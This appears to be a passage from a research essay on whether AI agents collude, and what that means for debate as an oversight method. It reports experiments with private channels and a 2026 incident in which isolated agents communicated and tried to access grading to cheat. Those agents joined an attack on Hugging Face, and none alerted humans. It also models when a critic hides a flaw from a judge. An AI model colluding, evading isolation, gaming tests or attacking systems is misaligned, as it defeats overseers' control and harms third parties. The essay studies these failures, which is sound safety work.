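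Suppose the best possible score is 100 and the team gets 88. Its overall regret is 12, which might be due to poor teamwork. If each suspected colluder could have gained only 1 more point while each of the others could have gained 5, the coalition advantage is 4, which suggests the colluders got the better tasks. Separately, GPT-5.4 reads the agents' conversations and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

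The main experiment gave two members of a team a private channel and compared the results with those of teams without one. In one version, the two agents had the same instructions as everyone else. In the other, they also had instructions to maximise their combined reward.

| Effect of the private channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
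| Models whose conversation score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

With ordinary instructions, the coalition advantage was higher with the private channel in 11 of 19 models, which could easily happen by chance. The average increase was 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The conversation score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). The private channel therefore clearly changed what the agents said, but these results don't show a clear effect on their actions.

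Even the change in conversation may be partly innocent. In one of the paper's examples of collusion without instructions, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner avoid duplicating it, which sounds like ordinary teamwork. A private channel also gives two agents more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues couldn't fully separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

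Some agents that did have instructions to collude weren't very good at it. Better options were available to Kimi-K2 agents, but they gained no significant advantage even when they could choose their tasks first. Offers to trade favours with the rest of the team sometimes backfired because both colluders went for the same task. In the worst case, their regret was 2.77 times as high as without such offers.

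These failures weaken the claim that AI agents will find a way to make deals work, at least for the models tested. More capable models might coordinate better, although the larger models in this experiment gained less from an unprompted private channel than the smaller ones. GPT-4.1-mini gained a significant advantage in a follow-up with 50 runs of each kind, but Nakamura and colleagues had chosen it because its earlier result was high.

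Colluding in a debate would also be easier. The agents in these teams had to divide several tasks without getting in each other's way, whereas a critic only has to keep quiet about a flaw. Results from a simulated hospital suggest that whether collusion works depends partly on the agents' roles. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often didn't. A lone critic has at least as much control over whether the judge hears about a flaw as that agent had over supplies.

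### Agents that took risks for one another

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI provides evidence from outside experiments on collusion. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Within about five days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

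The agents had a strong common interest. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they wanted to know how the test would be graded so that they could cheat. One agent's discovery could help them all. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
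|---|---|
| Learning about the grading program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the cooperation was therefore compatible with self-interest. But some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt, to get information for the others. Some arranged for information about the grading to reach the others after their own run had ended, too late to help themselves. The investigators paraphrased one of these agents as reasoning that this would be altruistic. Wijk and colleagues also saw little sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

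The sacrifices were often smaller than they looked. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that it had no score left to lose, while the experiment could save "hundreds". Another volunteer had plenty of time left but decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments prepared to run it, then backed out because the likely benefit didn't justify the risk to its own task.

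Even a slight concern for others could explain many of these choices. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and by giving that up it could raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. Together the others would gain 3 expected passes, and the agent would lose 0.02. It would volunteer if it valued each of the others' success at more than about 0.7% of its own. If its chance of passing were 80%, that threshold would be about 27%.

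The agents cooperated without the enforceable deals that Yudkowsky describes. They developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing risky actions, and they often followed them. One agent asked permission to email a real person and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. After problems with impersonation, at least 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, although one apparently trusted a signature without checking it. The agents were starting to make their promises more credible, but much of the cooperation happened before they had ways to do so.

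The incident also bears on Drexler's hope that a single defector could spoil a large conspiracy. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Nobody had offered them a reward for reporting, so their silence doesn't show that leniency schemes would fail. Apart from their number, the agents met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Nearly all were copies of one model, they could talk freely, and they stayed in contact for days. A large group of such agents may contain no defector unless the overseer gives them a reason and a way to report.

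### Limits of the investigation

The investigators had six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They couldn't run the research model themselves, so they couldn't test whether it would make the same choices under different conditions. Their scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. If so, the agents may have been repeating behaviour that once earned a reward but no longer did.

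The amount of data was another problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. They checked samples but largely had to trust the model. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it lied to them.

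Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the table of motives in detail, so the claims about motives are less reliable than the message counts and the agents' recorded actions. The quotations they give show that some agents wrote about helping others, but not how much this influenced their actions.

### When a critic values its partner's reward

Concern for other agents would change the earlier model of a proposer and a critic. Suppose the critic values each unit of the proposer's payoff at w times a unit of its own. If it exposes the flaw, it gains g and the proposer loses g, so exposure is worth (1 − w)g to the critic. Silence gives the critic its own outside stake, b, plus w times the proposer's stake, a. The critic stays silent without any payment if

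w > (g − b)/(g + a).

With g = 1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, w must be above 0.75. That is far more concern for others than most of the sacrifices in the OpenAI incident required, because a critic gives up a likely win to help a single partner. A larger reward makes unpaid silence less likely, since w must be above about 0.97 when g = 10.

Weaker concern for the proposer could still make the critic easier to bribe. With w = 0.5 and the original reward, the critic would stay silent for a payment above 0.6, while a selfish critic would need more than 0.9.

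If neither debater has an outside stake, the critic exposes the flaw for any w below 1. Strictly opposed rewards therefore stop working only if the critic values the other debater's reward as much as its own, as two copies of one model might. This arithmetic is illustrative, and nobody has measured w for a trained debater.

### What is known about trained debaters

None of these studies trained debaters on strictly opposed rewards. Cahyono, Zeng and Rudzicz, and Nakamura and colleagues all used trained models with fixed weights. Their results therefore don't contradict Christiano's regret argument, which concerns the behaviour that training reinforces. Cahyono's agents kept a habit that lost them reward for a few episodes, but training would keep adjusting a critic that lost reward in the same way.

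Kenton and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they trained debaters on such rewards, although they were measuring whether debate kept the judge reliable, not looking for collusion. Their critic, Bob, learned to invent errors. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both results fit Christiano's expectation that a critic trained on its immediate reward will attack its opponent rather than protect it.

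Their test with misleading instructions is weaker evidence about collusion, because Alice's accuracy also rose when she trained without a critic. Her own reward was therefore enough to partly overcome the instructions, regardless of what Bob did.

In these experiments, the debaters also had no evident interest in getting a false answer accepted, so they had little reason to make a deal. No published experiment seems to have given trained debaters such an interest while keeping their rewards strictly opposed. A researcher could run that experiment and count how often the critic leaves out flaws that it reports when asked alone about the same answer.
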